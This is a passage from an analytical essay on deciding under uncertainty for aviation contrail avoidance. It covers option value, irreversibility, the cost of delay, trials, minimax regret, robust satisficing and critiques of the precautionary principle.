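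Gollier and colleagues then added the rule that society cannot remove pollution faster than it decays, which gives an extra reason for restraint. In simulations with γ = 0.5, the prospect of learning cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the rule and to less than 2 with it. With γ = 2, the prospect of learning favoured more consumption and the rule favoured less, so the result depended on how much society expected to learn.

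Later work has not settled how widely the case for restraint applies. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* reports that irreversibility favours caution in more situations than economists had recognised, though not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption over time. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, conclude that the advice to do more now because we will know more later has "a weak economic basis". These results concern only how much the expectation of learning should strengthen or weaken the case for prevention. They do not show that prevention is a bad idea when its expected benefit exceeds its cost.

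### Two irreversibilities

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's forest example had one irreversible option, but pollution policy has two, because waiting can do lasting damage and acting can use up money that can't be recovered. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) includes both in one example.

A policy costs $2 billion and stops emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the stock decays annually. In ten years society will learn whether the true damage per ton is $10 or $30 a year, which are equally likely. At a discount rate of 4%, the policy prevents $2.5 billion of expected damage, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $0.5 billion. Waiting the ten years is still slightly better. It saves $1.33 billion in expected costs, because society may never need to spend the money, and adds $1.24 billion in expected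 damage.

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, waiting does more lasting damage, and acting now is better by $0.16 billion. If society can recover 90% of the cost by cancelling the policy after ten years, acting now is better by $0.10 billion.

More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in this example. If the possible damage is $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, the advantage of waiting grows from $0.09 billion to $0.51 billion. Although the worst case is now worse, society would adopt the policy in that case whether or not it had waited. Waiting helps when the damage proves low, because society avoids spending $2 billion on a policy that isn't worth it. If the damage is $0, the policy has no benefit and all of that money would be wasted.

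CO2 stays in the air for centuries, but power stations and factories are also expensive to replace. Pindyck says we do not know which of these irreversibilities matters more for climate policy in general. He thinks the risk of a catastrophe is a separate reason to act early, as a kind of insurance.

### What can an airline undo?

Contrail avoidance seems at first like a strong case for waiting. An airline can stop making contrails at any time and their forcing will soon disappear, but it cannot undo the CO2 emissions from the extra fuel burned to avoid them.

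The social cost of carbon already includes the damage a tonne of CO2 does over its whole life, and a 100-year metric includes much of it. Treating the permanence of CO2 as a further reason to wait would count it twice.

The sunk cost in Pindyck's example favours waiting because a single payment covers many years of benefits and can't be recovered if it proves to be a mistake. The extra fuel burned to reroute a night flight brings only the benefit of rerouting that flight. If the airline learns next year that avoidance doesn't work, it can stop, having wasted only one year's extra fuel. If the world's airlines burned 0.3% more fuel for ten years and achieved nothing, the extra CO2 would equal that from about 11 days of ordinary flying, assuming constant traffic.

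In the model of Gollier and colleagues, contrails have a δ close to zero because this year's contrails will be gone by next year, although the oceans retain some of their heat. The prospect of learning more therefore gives little reason to make either more or fewer contrails now. Rerouting is more like the rented equipment. An airline should start if it expects the coming year's reroutings to do more good than harm, and review the decision as evidence arrives.

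Some costs can't be recovered, such as those of connecting forecasts to planning software and training controllers, but Contrails.org expects forecasting, research and staff to cost far less than the extra fuel. A law requiring airlines to avoid contrails would also be harder to reverse than a change to a flight plan.

### The cost of ten years' delay

*The Climate Opportunities and Risks of Contrail Avoidance* estimates how much warming would result from delaying contrail avoidance. It models a programme that expands from zero to worldwide coverage over ten years and then removes all contrail forcing, while the distance flown grows by 3% a year.

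| Programme starts | Warming avoided in 2050 (95% range) | Peak contrail warming |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0.044 K (0.019 to 0.078) | 0.038 K in 2038 |
| 2040 | 0.036 K (0.015 to 0.062) | 0.043 K in 2043 |
| 2045 | 0.010 K (0.004 to 0.016) | 0.049 K in 2048 |

Starting in 2045 instead of 2035 gives up 0.034 K of avoided warming, or 78% of the benefit. Because the benefit is proportional to effectiveness, a programme that starts in 2035 and removes only 22% of contrail forcing does as much by 2050 as one that starts in 2045 and removes all of it. The researchers conclude that the greatest climate risk is inaction.

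Comparing temperatures in 2050 makes delay look worse than comparing them in a later year would. A programme that begins in 2045 is only half phased in by 2050, so the first five years of delay add 0.008 K of warming and the next five add 0.026 K. After 2050 the gap would shrink as the late programme took full effect and the surface cooled. The extra warmth in the meantime would still have caused damage, but the 0.034 K difference would not be permanent.

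The researchers also tried a deliberately bad case, in which avoidance removes only 25% of contrail forcing, airlines burn 10% more fuel and traffic stops growing after 2045. They ran it 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain physics. Avoidance reduced warming in every run in 2050 and in 9,096 runs in 2100. The average benefit was 15 times the added CO2 warming in 2050 but only 3 times in 2100, because the CO2 accumulates while the benefit from avoiding contrails levels off. When airlines burn 0.35% more fuel, a more realistic figure, the benefit in 2100 was 86 times the added warming.

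For these figures, the researchers assumed that a unit of effective forcing from contrails warms the surface as much as a unit from CO2. Bickel and colleagues found about 40% as much. The researchers acknowledge that this would shrink their contrail results to about 40%, but maintain that their conclusions would not change. That is right for the likely fuel penalty, where 86 would fall to about 34. In the bad case, 3 would fall to 1.2, and far fewer than 9,096 runs would show a benefit in 2100. The extra warming from delay would shrink from 0.034 K to about 0.014 K.

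All the runs also use the same assumption, that avoidance removes 25% of contrail forcing, so they cannot show what would happen if bad forecasts sent as many aircraft into humid air as out of it. But they imply that, at a 0.35% fuel penalty and the lower efficacy, a programme would need to remove only about 0.7% of contrail forcing to offset its own CO2 warming in 2100.

### The case for waiting

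David Lee, Keith Shine and colleagues at four British universities reviewed the options in 2023 and advised against acting yet. According to GreenAir News, they had very low confidence in contrail avoidance. Forecasters could not predict humidity accurately enough for individual flights, and nobody had robust statistics on whether diversions had worked. They warned that acting could add to aviation's climate impact and lead to "nugatory and expensive efforts which are not easily reversed".

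The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, took a similar position in 2024. It recommended that until 2030 the industry put cutting CO2 ahead of uncertain gains from avoiding contrails, while fitting more aircraft with humidity sensors and improving the models. Its members would pay for the extra fuel, so they have an interest in waiting, but the sensors would be useful either way.

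*Managing complexity*, a report by Kunkel, López de la Osa García and Vitry (2026) for the campaign group Transport & Environment, argues against waiting. "We already know enough to act," they write. They think it is riskier to allow years of avoidable warming while waiting for perfect data than to waste some fuel.

Each side is right about a different decision. The American Airlines trial has since provided some of the statistics that Lee and colleagues found missing, at least for the length of visible contrails. A working programme would do more good than harm even at low estimates of efficacy, so much of the remaining physical uncertainty has little bearing on whether to start. By the test of the 60% study, waiting for a better estimate has little value for that decision.

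Two discoveries could reverse the decision. Avoidance might fail across a busy airspace, because the forecasts are too poor or because aircraft moving out of humid air get in each other's way. It might also take far more fuel than simulations suggest. Lee and colleagues' caution is reasonable on these points, since nobody has tried avoidance on that scale. But it isn't a good reason simply to wait, because nobody will find out whether either problem is real without trying avoidance on that scale.

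### Buying information

Arrow and Fisher assumed that people learn more over time whatever they do, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. Better climate models and humidity sensors fit that description. Other knowledge comes only from acting, and a trial is the simplest way to get it without full adoption.

The equipment described earlier may prevent $20 million of harm a year or none. In this example, the company can also try it at a tenth of full scale for a year, at a tenth of the cost, and the trial shows which is true. The company cannot reuse any equipment it buys for the trial. The table gives the expected gain over ten years in millions of dollars.

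| Cost at full scale | How the truth emerges | Adopt fully now | Wait a year, then decide | Run a trial, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million at the start | With time | 20 | 50 | 43 |
| $80 million at the start | Only by trying | 20 | 10 | 43 |
| $8 million a year, can stop | Only by trying | 56 | 50 | 54 |
| $12 million a year, can stop | Only by trying | 34 | 30 | 36 |

Waiting is best when the cost is sunk and the evidence will arrive whether or not the company acts. If the company can learn only by trying, a trial is best when full adoption has a large sunk cost or would probably lose money in its first year. Full adoption is best when the company can stop at any time and expects to gain from the start. In the last row, the measure costs $12 million a year and prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it fails the simple expected-value rule, but it is still worth trying because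 the company will keep it only if it works.

A trial leaves some ordinary flights for comparison, an advantage the table omits. If every aircraft avoids contrails, the only possible comparison is between the periods before and after the change, which would be weak evidence because weather varies so much from year to year.

For contrails, the best choice differs between flights. Kunkel and colleagues calculate that flights on autumn and winter nights made up only 10% of European traffic in 2019 but caused 25% of the contrail warming. Models agree better about night flights, and controllers have more room to move aircraft. Those flights resemble the third row, so airlines could begin with them now. Avoidance in crowded daytime airspace might disrupt traffic and need new procedures. It is closer to the second or fourth row, so a trial should come first. Kunkel and colleagues ask for large publicly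 funded trials and financial support for airlines that take part in avoidance, rather than an immediate obligation on every flight.

The European Union began by collecting data. Since January 2025, its emissions trading rules have required airlines to monitor and report the non-CO2 effects of their flights, including contrails. For the first two years, the requirement mainly covers flights within the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Under the rules as they stood in January 2026, it was to extend automatically to flights into and out of the area from 2027. Kunkel and colleagues urged the EU to keep that extension. The extension matters because long-haul flights made up less than 10% of European departures in 2019 but caused around 40% of the contrail warming from those departures.

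Reports of this kind can show which airlines and routes probably cause the most warming, and regulators would need that information to reward avoidance. But the estimates come from contrail models, and the scheme does not require anyone to reroute, so it can run for years without showing whether rerouting works.

Operation Blue Skies, a British trial, is designed to find that out. It will take place in Shanwick airspace, the eastern half of the North Atlantic, where more than 1,000 flights a day cause about 5% of the world's contrail warming, according to the Contrails.org announcement *Operation Blue Skies*. The programme lasts 30 months and includes two four-month test periods, in the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28, each with about 20 to 40 test days. Earlier trials mostly relied on airlines to request each manoeuvre. In this one, the air traffic control company NATS will use contrail forecasts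 to coordinate small altitude changes across the airspace when traffic is light. Industry and the UK government share the cost.

The trial risks very little. If all 1,000 daily flights emitted 2 extra tonnes of CO2 on 40 test days each winter, the total over both winters would be 160,000 tonnes, about 0.02% of a year's emissions from world aviation. The real figure should be far lower because most flights will not need to move. Airlines and regulators will learn whether controllers can safely move many aircraft at once and whether fewer contrails then appear in satellite images. Flights on the same night share forecast errors, so the 80 test days will provide closer to 80 independent observations than 80,000.

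Google leads the project and Contrails.org helps to design it, so it matters that researchers at Imperial College London and Cambridge will provide an outside check. Sebastian Eastham, one of the Imperial researchers, says in Imperial's *World's first trial to test if flightpath changes could cut aviation's climate impact* that the field still needs real-world evidence that its existing tools are good enough. Eastham and Marc Stettler, who leads Imperial's part, also co-wrote *The Climate Opportunities and Risks of Contrail Avoidance*, which calls inaction the main risk. Neither page mentions that they have any stake in Google's forecasts, but they have already taken a public position on whether to go ahead. It would help if the team published its criteria for success and the flight and satellite data, so that sceptics such as Lee and Shine could check the result.

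## What can be decided without probabilities?

The expected-value rule, caps on the risk of net harm and the value of information all require probabilities, which people facing deep uncertainty may be unable to agree on. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises analysts who avoid this problem by adopting one theory and making exact predictions from it. Manski recommends that they keep every theory that fits the evidence and look for a policy that is reasonable across all of them. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for finding such a policy.

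In this illustrative example, a regulator is choosing a policy for a whole fleet, and harm is measured relative to the harm from the fleet's CO2. The contrail harm is 0.02, 0.15 or 2, the bottom, centre and top of the range that Johansson and colleagues found. Targeted rerouting moves only the flights with the most harmful predicted contrails. It removes 60% of the contrail harm and adds 0.001 through extra fuel. General rerouting moves every flight with a predicted contrail, removes 90% and adds 0.01. The table gives the net gain from each policy. For targeted rerouting with a contrail harm of 0.15, the net gain is 0.6 × 0.15 − 0.001 = 0.089.

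| Policy | Contrail harm 0.02 | Contrail harm 0.15 | Contrail harm 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rerouting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.79 |
| Targeted rerouting | 0.011 | 0.089 | 1.199 | 0.591 |
| General rerouting | 0.008 | 0.125 | 1.79 | 0.003 |

Doing nothing is the worst policy whatever the size of the contrail harm, so the regulator can rule it out without knowing any probabilities. The regulator still has to decide how much to reroute. At the medium estimate of climate damage, adding the price of fuel would not change how the policies rank in any column.

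### The worst outcome and the worst mistake

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a gain of 0.011 for targeted rerouting and 0.008 for general rerouting, so under this rule the regulator picks targeted rerouting. This choice gains an extra 0.003 if contrails do little harm, but gives up 0.591 if they do a lot.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If G(a, s) is the gain from policy a in state s, the regret is

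R(a, s) = max G(b, s) − G(a, s),

where the maximum is over all the available policies b. Targeted rerouting has a regret of 0.591 if the harm is 2, while general rerouting never falls more than 0.003 short of the best choice. The regulator therefore picks general rerouting.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared maximin and minimax regret on problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios. They drew every cost at random between 0 and 1. Maximin, which chooses the option with the lowest worst-case cost, gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. Minimising the expected cost, which requires knowing that the scenarios are equally likely, would have given 0.325. So minimax regret did nearly as well as knowing the probabilities, though maximin was only slightly worse.

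Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism, also in 1951. The decision-maker chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and gives each option the score

λ × best outcome + (1 − λ) × worst outcome.

With λ = 0, this is maximin. In the table, general rerouting scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.5%, so only an extreme pessimist would choose targeted rerouting.

The Hurwicz rule ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains how Hurwicz derived this from conditions that look harmless. Suppose a ranking does not change when the states are relabelled, or when two states that neither option distinguishes are merged. Option A is bad in states 1 and 2 and good in state 3, while option B is good in states 1 and 2 and bad in state 3. Merging states 1 and 2 leaves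 each option with one good state and one bad one, so the options must rank equally, even though A is bad in two of the original states and B in only one. Anyone who finds this absurd has to let two states count for more than one, which is already a step towards probabilities. That is the best defence of the rule, but ignoring intermediate outcomes is still a serious drawback. In the table, the central estimate of 0.15 has no influence on the choice under maximin, minimax regret or the Hurwicz rule.

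### If rerouting can fail

Doing nothing is no longer the worst policy in every state if we add one in which forecasts are so poor that rerouted aircraft cause as much contrail warming as they would have on their original routes. The extra fuel then achieves nothing, so the net gain is −0.001 for targeted rerouting, −0.01 for general rerouting and 0 for no rerouting.

Under maximin, the regulator now does nothing, however small the possible loss. Under minimax regret, the regulator still picks general rerouting, whose largest regret rises only from 0.003 to 0.01. Assuming the targeted version did net harm of less than 0.591, the regulator would prefer it only if general rerouting did net harm of more than 0.591. Under the Hurwicz rule, the regulator picks general rerouting if λ is above 1.5% and does nothing only if λ is below about 0.08%.

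The same example shows why Savage objected to maximin. Suppose a study could reveal the true state before the regulator chooses. Under maximin, the regulator would pay nothing for it, because in the worst case the study would show that rerouting fails and the cost of the study would be wasted. Under minimax regret, the regulator would pay up to 0.01. According to *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015), Savage's main objection was that someone using maximin might choose to ignore even "extensive" information. But Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw.

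### What counts as the worst case?

These gains are measured relative to doing nothing, so doing nothing always scores zero, even though contrails do harm when nobody reroutes. If the regulator instead adds the remaining contrail harm to the harm from extra fuel, the worst totals in the original three states are 2 for no rerouting, 0.801 for targeted rerouting and 0.21 for general rerouting, so maximin now favours general rerouting.

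Counting total harm creates a different problem. Suppose rerouting might fail when contrail harm is 2. The three policies then have their worst outcomes when it fails, with totals of 2, 2.001 and 2.01. A regulator following maximin would choose to do nothing because that saves 0.001 in a state that is terrible under every policy, even though it forgoes a gain of 1.79 if rerouting works. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example from energy planning, in which a worst-case rule could make the number of power stations to build depend on the cost of hydrogen infrastructure, which is the same whatever the planners choose. Minimax regret avoids this problem because harm that no policy can prevent cancels out.

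The best defence of maximin is that it guarantees a minimum gain. In the original table, a regulator who chooses targeted rerouting can assure everyone, whatever they believe about the probabilities, that the gain will be at least 0.011. That would matter a great deal if any smaller gain were intolerable, but general rerouting guarantees 0.008, which is nearly as good.

Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose policy A gains 8 in one state and 2 in another, while B gains 3 and 6. The largest regret is 4 for A and 5 for B, so the regulator picks A. Then a firm proposes C, which gains 0 and 9. The largest regrets become 7 for A, 5 for B and 8 for C, so the regulator switches to B. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract could exploit this.

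They also describe a set of axioms by Stoye under which minimax regret is the only acceptable rule. Under one of these axioms, a new option can change the choice among the old ones only if it does better than all of them in some state. C meets this condition because it gains 9 in a state where A gains only 2. On this view, C is relevant even if nobody picks it, because it shows that a larger gain was possible. This reply is reasonable when C is a real alternative, but not when a firm proposes it only to influence the result. In the contrail table, no new policy could make targeted rerouting preferable to general rerouting. Even removing every contrail for free would gain at most 2, which would raise the largest regret for general rerouting only to 0.21.

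The choice of scenarios can matter as much as the choice of options. If the regulator has to set a single quantity, such as the share of flights to reroute, Anderson and Zachary's result implies that at most two scenarios determine the answer. An argument about probabilities can then become an argument about which scenarios to include. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) raises a similar objection to earlier studies that applied minimax regret to climate policy, because they assumed without justification that one of six prominent climate models was correct. The contrail result depends less on which scenarios are included, since general rerouting remains the choice unless the regulator rules out every harm above 0.04.

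States of the world can also represent disagreements about values. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) treats the discount rate as one of the unknowns, so the planner need not decide whether Nordhaus or Stern is right. The contrail range from 0.02 to 2 already partly represents such disagreements.

### Using a set of probabilities

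People who can't agree on one probability may still agree that some are unreasonable. For such cases, Gilboa and Schmeidler set out maximin expected utility in 1989. The decision-maker keeps a set C of probability distributions, calculates each option's expected utility under all of them, and judges the option by the lowest:

V(a) = min E_p[u(a)] over all p in C.

If C contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. If it contains every possible distribution, it is maximin.

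Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from assumptions about preferences. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion, which says that someone who is indifferent between two options finds a random mixture of them at least as good as either, since a mixture can hedge one unknown against another. Ellsberg's urns show why this is appealing. Tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on gives an even chance of winning, whatever the unknown urn contains.

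In the original table, only the average contrail harm under each distribution matters. If that average is m, the expected gain is 0.6m − 0.001 for targeted rerouting and 0.9m − 0.01 for general rerouting, so general rerouting is better when m exceeds 0.03. The average falls below 0.03 only if a distribution gives the lowest harm a probability of more than 92%. Maximin expected utility therefore favours general rerouting unless the regulator considers such a distribution reasonable. If failure is possible and the harm is 0.15, general rerouting remains the choice until some distribution in the set gives failure a probability above 80%, and doing nothing becomes the choice only at about 99%.

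*Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses such a set to separate two kinds of justification. A choice is "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in the set. It is "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. In the original table, choosing either kind of rerouting over none is objectively rational. Choosing one kind over the other is not objectively rational if the average harm is above 0.03 in some distributions and below it in others.

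Using a set of probabilities can make people abandon their own plans. Suppose records show that a humid layer lies north of a route on half of all nights and south on the other half. A southern detour saves 10 tonnes of CO2-equivalent if the layer is to the north and adds 4 tonnes if it is to the south, so it saves 3 tonnes on average. The airline then gets a sensor that indicates where the layer is, but nobody knows how accurate it is, only that it is right between 20% and 80% of the time. Whether the sensor reads "north" or "south", the probability that the layer is to the north could now be anything from 20% to 80%. If that probability is 20%, the detour adds 1.2 tonnes on average. An airline that follows maximin expected utility judges the detour by this worst case, so it will refuse the detour whatever the reading, although it wanted the detour before it saw the reading.

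This is called dynamic inconsistency. The best response is to choose a complete plan before the reading arrives and keep to it. Here the best plan in advance is to take the detour whatever the reading, and an airline could write that into its planning software. But the airline would then have to follow a plan that is no longer best by its own rule, which would be harder after a sensor reading than after signing a contract.

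Minimizing regret can cause similar trouble when choices come one after another, because it is unclear whether to count opportunities the decision-maker has already passed up. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, find conditions that guarantee a form of consistency if those opportunities still count.

### Higher stakes, wider sets

Maximin expected utility does not determine which probabilities belong in the set. Including every probability the evidence allows can make people far too cautious, while a narrow set brings back false precision. The economist Brian Hill proposed in 2013 that the width of the set should depend on the stakes. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill applied the idea to reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in *Climate Change Assessments*.

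Boarding a bus without a ticket and building a nuclear plant near a town both carry a small, imprecise probability of a bad outcome. If the gains and losses from the plant were all 100,000 times larger than those from the bus ride, a person using expected utility or maximin expected utility would have to treat the two decisions alike. Hill thinks it is reasonable to be more careful about the plant. He gives the decision-maker a series of nested sets of probabilities, with the best estimates in the smallest. Higher stakes call for more confidence that the set includes the right probabilities, and therefore for a wider set. The decision-maker then applies a rule such as maximin expected utility to that set.

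The IPCC already qualifies many of its probabilities with levels of confidence. For example, it had medium confidence that there was less than a 10% chance that doubling CO2 would eventually warm the planet by more than 6 °C. In an illustration by Bradley and colleagues, the same evidence gives high confidence that the chance is below 20%. A city might use the 10% figure to plan a cheap drain and the 20% figure to plan a sea wall. Scientists provide these nested ranges of probabilities, and decision-makers judge the stakes and how cautious to be. Hill's approach needs only the order of the confidence levels, whereas some rival models need a numerical weight for each probability distribution.

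For contrails, the direction of this extra caution depends on what the regulator measures. The sets in this table are invented.

| Confidence required | Average contrail harm | Choice by net gain | Choice by total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.15 | General | General |
| Medium | 0.05 to 0.6 | General | General |
| High | 0.01 to 1.5 | Targeted | General |
| Very high | 0.001 to 2 | None | General |

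If the regulator measures gains against doing nothing, the worst case is that contrails do little harm and the fuel is wasted, so higher stakes lead to less rerouting. If it measures total harm, the worst case is that contrails do a great deal of harm, so it still chooses general rerouting however wide the set is. Total harm fits Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory better, because their rule applies to whole outcomes. The two measures can rank the options differently because the difference between them varies with the state. A constant difference would leave the ranking unchanged.

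It is also hard to be sure that two groups of scientists mean the same thing by "high confidence". Bradley and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a common scale. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* criticises a related model by the same three researchers, arguing that the IPCC could not apply it coherently and that it might mislead readers. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply to a critical comment on that model and describe the model as an incremental way to make the IPCC's findings more consistent and more useful for decisions. Even with a common scale, a regulator would struggle to judge the stakes of contrail avoidance, because they depend on a harm that nobody can measure.

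### Good enough in most futures

The researchers who developed the idea of deep uncertainty often recommend robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes this as asking what outcome would be good enough, then seeking the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application by Robalino and Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and the two together. They used a computer model to examine 1,611 combinations of assumptions, then varied the five assumptions that mattered most. They measured each policy's regret and looked for one with low regret throughout. The tax and subsidy together could beat the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the new technology became more productive at larger scale or people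 learned about it by using it. The last step in this method is to search for futures in which the favoured policy fails, then revise the policy.

Which policy succeeds in more states depends on how large a gain the regulator counts as good enough. In the original contrail table, if the regulator requires a gain of at least 0.01, targeted rerouting succeeds in all three states and general rerouting in two. If it requires at least 0.1, general rerouting succeeds in two and targeted rerouting in one. Critics call such thresholds arbitrary.

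Mogensen and Thorstad defend thresholds by comparing the decision to a vote. Suppose general rerouting does best under 60% of the reasonable probability distributions and targeted rerouting does best under the other 40%. If each distribution counts as one vote for the option that does best under it, general rerouting wins. But if someone lists two slightly different versions of general rerouting, they may get 30% each, and targeted rerouting wins. Approval voting avoids splitting the vote this way, because each distribution can count as a vote for every option that meets the threshold. This works only if the threshold doesn't depend on which other options are listed. Robert Lempert and his colleagues usually define "good enough" as low regret, which does depend on them, so Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed threshold instead. They concede that other voting methods, which need no threshold,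 might be better still.

Their other concern is that robust satisficing may implicitly rely on probabilities, because counting the futures in which an option succeeds resembles treating them as equally likely. They have a possible reply when the rule counts probability distributions, since none of these has to be the "true" one. They find the objection harder to answer when the rule counts futures, because exactly one future will happen.

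In the contrail table, whether the regulator has to weight the states depends on the standard a policy must meet. Suppose the regulator adds the state in which rerouting fails and accepts a regret of up to 0.002. Targeted rerouting meets this limit if rerouting fails or the harm is 0.02, and general rerouting meets it if the harm is 0.15 or 2. Each meets it in two states out of four, so the regulator can't choose between them without deciding which states deserve more weight. If the regulator instead requires a fixed minimum gain, whichever kind of rerouting achieves it in more states also achieves it everywhere the other does, so the regulator needs no weights. If the harm can take any value, not just the three in the table, targeted rerouting is the more robust choice for required gains below 0.017, and general rerouting for those above. People who disagree about the required gain can still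 agree on a policy if their figures are on the same side of 0.017.

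## What does the precautionary principle require?

Governments facing an uncertain harm are more likely to invoke the precautionary principle than to fill in a table of outcomes. The term covers a family of principles under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against a serious threat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they arose partly from regret over substances such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease until it was too late to prevent severe damage.

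### Three official versions

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments may not cite a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". A government can still refuse a measure because it costs too much.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version, the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It calls for precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established. It drops the words "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective", and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

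The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a procedure for applying the principle. Officials first obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. If the evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine the risk, politicians decide how much risk is acceptable. They must compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, giving public health more weight than economic considerations. They may then choose a ban, a research project or no measure.

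### Damage, knowledge and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson divided precautionary principles into three parts. The damage condition describes the harm that matters, the knowledge condition sets how strong the evidence must be, and the remedy is what to do if both conditions hold. Changing any of the three can change what the principle requires. The first two rows below use Johansson and colleagues' results for North Atlantic flights with a 1% fuel penalty.

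| Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrail does more harm than the extra CO2 | At least 50% sure | Reroute | 33% to 35% of flights move |
| Contrail does more harm than the extra CO2 | At least 95% sure | Reroute | 21% to 24% of flights move |
| Contrail does irreversible damage | At least 50% sure | Reroute | Hardly any flights move, because a contrail's forcing ends within hours |
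| Contrail does more harm than the extra CO2 | At least 50% sure | Fit humidity sensors | No flights move |

The third row makes it harder to use the Rio wording to argue for rerouting, because the contrails may be the more serious harm but the CO2 from the extra fuel lasts longer. Manson later complained, in a review of Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that writers leave words such as "irreversible" and "catastrophic" undefined. Steel seems to use "irreversible" for damage that takes a long time to repair, and Manson asks how long that has to be.

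### Does the principle forbid everything?

Sunstein's best-known objection concerns strong versions of the principle. It has three premises:

1. The principle forbids any step that might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative.
2. Regulating carries some such risk, and so does not regulating.
3. A government has to do one or the other.

The strongest forms of the precautionary principle forbid whatever the government does, so Sunstein calls them incoherent in *Precautions & nature*. Weak versions like the Rio wording avoid the contradiction, but Sunstein considers them trivial because nobody demands absolute proof before taking a precaution.

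The charge of triviality is the easier one to answer. In several historical cases, opponents of regulation argued that nobody had conclusively proved the harm, and the Rio wording rules that argument out. It would not answer critics of contrail avoidance such as Lee and Shine, who also object that rerouting itself might harm the climate.

The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein's charge of incoherence applies to a version of the principle that nobody needs to hold. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that many had led to no regulation or only to mild measures, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. This suggests that regulators have more often erred by waiting. The evidence may be lopsided, though, because a useful product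 that nobody developed for fear of regulation is harder to find than a disease caused by asbestos.

Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that several other replies fail. One is to ignore threats when the evidence for them falls below a fixed threshold, but the contradiction returns if the evidence for the precaution's own side effects passes that threshold. Another is to consider only the danger at hand. A surgeon giving antibiotics before an operation would then consider the infection they may prevent, but not the resistant bacteria they may encourage. Steel sees no good reason to leave out a plausible and significant harm.

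Another reply is that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. Steel points out that this counts against regulation, because regulators who impose a rule cause whatever harm the rule does.

### Peterson's theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the principle conflicts with basic conditions of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the premises of Peterson's main theorem:

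- **Precaution.** If two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, prefer the one less likely to do so, provided that the difference is large enough and neither chance is negligible.
- **Trade-offs.** If an option's ordinary prospects get worse, some noticeable fall in its chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for it.
- **Dominance.** Do not prefer one option to another that does at least as well whatever happens.
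- **Ordering.** Rank all the options, without going round in circles.

The conflict is mainly between the first two premises, trade-off and precaution. Suppose option A has a 50% chance of an excellent result, a 48% chance of a good one and a 2% chance of catastrophe. Option B has a 40% chance of an excellent result, a 59% chance of a good one and a 1% chance of catastrophe. The trade-off premise implies that some pair like this must be exactly equally attractive, but the precaution premise implies that B must be better because catastrophe is half as likely.

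Boyer-Kassem makes three replies, two of which concern the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that people can list the possible outcomes, but some of the cases that most needed precaution came as surprises, such as the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Its trade-off premise also conflicts with the view of many supporters of precaution that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for a catastrophe.

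Boyer-Kassem's last reply is that Peterson's precaution premise counts only the most likely route to catastrophe. For example, a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant might have to choose between two plans. In the first, a single fault with a 10% chance of occurring would kill them. In the second, any of five faults would kill them, and each has a 5% chance of occurring. Peterson's premise favors the second plan because 5% is less than 10%, even though that plan's total risk of death is 25%.

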